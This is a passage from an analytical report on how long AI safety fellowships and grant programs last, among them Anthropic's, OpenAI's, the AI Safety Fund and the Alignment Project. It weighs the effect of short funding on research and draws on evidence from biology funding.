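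Anthropic's program never lacked applicants, so it could grow as fast as Anthropic could find mentors and money. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory on a personal website, cites a forum post that puts the program's acceptance rate near 1.6% on more than 2,000 applications, which would be a little over 30 places.

Anthropic could also shrink the program quickly, because each cohort lasts four months and the company commits to one group at a time. A cohort of 50 safety fellows costs a little over $6 million in stipends and computing. Once those fellows finish, Anthropic has no obligation to future applicants, and it could end the program without an announcement by not opening applications again.

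Anthropic's move to the stock market in 2026 has little effect on this. A public company has to report spending that would matter to its investors, but the fellowship has cost about 0.1% of revenue, so it could end without a noticeable change in the accounts.

OpenAI's Safety Fellowship is also a pilot. Its first cohort is under way and OpenAI has not promised another, as was the case with Anthropic's program in the summer of 2025. The best early sign that the fellowship will last would be OpenAI opening applications for a second cohort once the first finishes in February 2027.

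### Funds that depend on several donors

The AI Safety Fund continued after its first manager, the Meridian Institute, closed. The Frontier Model Forum took over the fund and announced 11 new grantees, but the fund is less independent of its corporate donors than it was under Meridian.

The fund is also running down. The Frontier Model Forum still put the total at just over $10 million nearly two years after the launch, so the donors can't have added much. More than $5 million went to the second group of grantees. The money left after paying for both groups and running costs is for "narrowly-scoped research projects" on urgent bottlenecks. Four of the world's richest AI developers could easily refill the fund, but there is no sign that they intend to.

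The Alignment Project has a stronger institution behind it but still missed its planned date for opening the next round. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the project's first 60 grants, it wrote that applications for that round would "open this summer". By August 2026 the institute thought another round unlikely that year, and the project's website gave no reason.

Money is one possible reason. The UK AI Security Institute says the first round awarded over £27 million, which is all the money the fund had announced. A second round would need new contributions from some of the fund's 16 listed backers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had promised its $7.5 million only for "the current round".

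Staff changes are another possible reason for the decision. Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist when it launched the project, has since left to lead Resolution. His departure may have had nothing to do with the decision, but running a competition with 800 applicants takes a lot of expert time, and Resolution is hiring from the same small field. The 41 shortlisted applicants who narrowly missed out now have to look for funding elsewhere.

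Google DeepMind and its partners have run only one call for research on multi-agent safety and have not committed to a second. Awards are due in autumn 2026, so the longest projects should still be running in late 2028.

DeepMind's older university funding has lasted much longer. Neil Lawrence took up the DeepMind professorship of machine learning at Cambridge in 2019 and kept it after DeepMind merged with Google Brain, Google's other main AI lab, in 2023. Michael Bronstein became DeepMind Professor of AI at Oxford in 2022. The company's scholarships also go through universities. Because the university employs the professor or admits and supports the student, a reorganisation at the company doesn't immediately end the work. A lab could pay for a chair in alignment on the same terms.

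### Why some programs survive

A program may last because it has a powerful supporter inside the company, because it helps the company hire, because the donor has already handed over the money, or because an outside body runs it. We have far too few cases to choose between these explanations statistically. Only one program has ended and only one has grown for two years. Those two have almost nothing in common, so any difference between OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2026 could be made to look like the cause.

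The Fast Grants best support the explanation that a program lasts when it has a champion inside the lab. Kahn's sources said that without Sutskever, the Superalignment team had nobody with enough influence to win arguments about computing. The grants probably had the same problem once Aschenbrenner and Leike were also gone. Leike had helped start the grants, and they stopped after he left OpenAI for Anthropic. The fellowship program he joined there flourished, and its announcements in 2024 and 2026 both open with his endorsement.

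That pattern is suggestive, but it doesn't show what would happen to Anthropic's program if Leike left. The program now has many defenders, with over 200 past fellows and mentors across several research areas. OpenAI's reorganisation in 2026 offers a better test. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported on 11 July that head of safety Johannes Heidecke was leaving and that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. This was two weeks before OpenAI was due to notify its new fellows. If the fellowship finishes on schedule and OpenAI opens a second round, that would show that a program can outlast the departure of the company's head of safety. If OpenAI drops it, people will see a repeat of 2024, though a pilot can also end because it didn't work well.

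More than 35% of past Anthropic fellows joined the company, which gives managers a concrete reason to keep funding the fellowship. In mid-2024, a manager defending the Fast Grants could cite only a few promising papers and some goodwill. These hires probably explain more of the fellowship's growth than any single supporter does, because other teams wanted fellows too once the safety program had shown that the format worked.

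It also implies that the fellowship depends on Anthropic's need for staff. If the company stopped hiring junior researchers, the fellowship would lose one of its main benefits when fellows most needed help finding jobs elsewhere. Anthropic has grown throughout the program, so nobody has seen how it would treat the fellowship during a hiring freeze.

OpenAI kept control of the 20% of computing it had committed and could reconsider that commitment every quarter. By contrast, once it has transferred $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a new executive who dislikes the grant cannot reverse it. The AI Safety Fund was likewise able to make awards in 2025 with money that companies had pledged in 2023. Payment in advance protects the projects it covers but does not fund the next round, which is why both funds could honour their grants while future applicants had nothing to apply for.

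An outside manager protects a program from changes inside one company but exposes it to changes at the manager. Meridian closed. The UK AI Security Institute announced a second round and then decided against it, and because it is part of a government department, it also depends on ministers and budgets. A lab controls the longest-running fellowship so far, and an outside body, Constellation, only helps to administer it.

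These cases suggest that labs keep running the programs they hire from, but that an individual project is more likely to continue if its funding is paid in advance. A researcher choosing between offers should probably care more about advance payment, because a lab can open applications to newcomers without continuing to fund a difficult project that is already two years in.

### What short funding does to research

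Most alignment fellowships are much shorter than a doctorate, which takes three or four years in Britain and often five or six in the United States. The table compares program lengths, taken from cleverhack and the programs' own terms, with a five-year doctorate.

| Support | Run by | Length | Share of a five-year doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA:AI Fellowship | Independent | 10 weeks | 4% |
| MATS | Independent | 12 weeks, with an optional 6–12 month extension | 5% without the extension |
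| LASR Labs | Independent | 13 weeks | 5% |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Lab | 4 months, with a possible extension | 7% without the extension |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Lab | Just under 5 months | 8% |
| Astra Fellowship | Independent | 5 months | 8% |
| OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship | Lab | 1 year | 20% |
| MATS Residency | Independent | 6–24 months | 10–40% |

The labs' fellowships last at least as long as most independent ones. Nearly all programs of both kinds suit quick experiments better than new theory.

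Relying on a succession of short grants is risky too. Suppose an ambitious project takes two years and the researcher has an 80% chance of getting each renewal. With annual grants, the project needs one renewal, so it has an 80% chance of being funded to the end. With four-month grants it needs five, and the chance falls to 33%. A sensible researcher would choose a smaller project, even though each renewal was likely. Anthropic doesn't offer repeated renewals like these, so a fellow with a two-year idea has to find another funder or get a job.

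Short placements also limit who can apply. Anthropic designed its pilot for mid-career professionals, who may have to give up a permanent job, a pension or health insurance to take part. Four months of good pay gives them less security than six would, and about two-thirds of fellows don't go on to join the company. People with savings, or with an employer who will hold their job open, can take that risk more easily than people who support a family.

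University departments usually expect to support a doctoral student for the whole degree. The OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship covered only one year, so a student still needed three or four more years of funding from somebody else. Professors may therefore use a lab's grant for a student who already has other funding, which is reasonable but brings fewer new people into the field than you would expect from the grant's size.

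### Long and short grants in biology

The best evidence on these effects comes from medical science. *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compared two ways of funding leading American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation, appoints scientists for five years at a time and lets them change direction. It is lenient at the first review, and if it doesn't renew scientists, it phases out their money over two years. The government's National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually funds a specific project for three to five years, judges the first renewal as strictly as any other, and stops paying when the grant ends.

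HHMI picks scientists who are already doing well, so Azoulay and colleagues compared them with winners of prestigious early-career prizes who had similar records before the HHMI appointments, rather than with the average NIH grantee. They then looked at how each group's output changed after the appointments.

Judging by the comparison, the HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than anything they had published before their appointment, and their research moved into newer topics. These results are what one would expect if secure funding leads people to take bigger risks, some of which fail.

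The study can't show how much of the difference came from the length of the funding. HHMI scientists also had more freedom, better feedback and a famous name on their CVs, and they may have had more money in total. HHMI's reviewers may also have selected scientists for promise that didn't show up in publication records. Even the shorter grants in the study lasted three years or more, about nine times as long as an Anthropic fellowship, so applying the result to a choice between four months and one year takes a good deal of guesswork.

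AI also moves much faster than biology. A researcher with a five-year plan to study one model's behaviour might find the model obsolete after the first year, and an experiment that takes months today could soon take days. Short programs let a lab change topics quickly and let newcomers find out whether they like the work without a long commitment. These are good arguments for a short first placement, but they are weaker for theory, which is the part of the field that OpenAI says outsiders should do. A proof about weak supervisors stays valid when a company releases a new model.

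### Cuts at independent funders

Independent funders don't always offer more security. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* lasts one year, and students can extend it only if the foundation has the money. It no longer pays tuition or living costs. Fellows get $7,000 a year for computing and conferences, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, and small grants for equipment. This is useful to students who already have a university stipend, but it doesn't cover living costs for those who need funding to start a doctorate.

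The Cooperative AI Foundation doesn't explain the cut. It made the cut the same year it joined the multi-agent call, so it may have decided that project grants were a better use of its money than stipends. A charity's program isn't necessarily permanent, even if no AI company controls it. The MATS Residency lasts longer, up to two years, and pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year, but cleverhack says it has room for no more than 30 people annually.

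Labs could reduce the harm from short funding without promising to run their programs forever. HHMI's two-year phase-out is one model, and a smaller version would be affordable. For example, Anthropic could give two more months of stipend to each safety fellow who doesn't join the company, at about $33,000 per person. For 100 fellows, of whom 65 don't join, this would add roughly $2.2 million to the $12.5 million the fellowships already cost.
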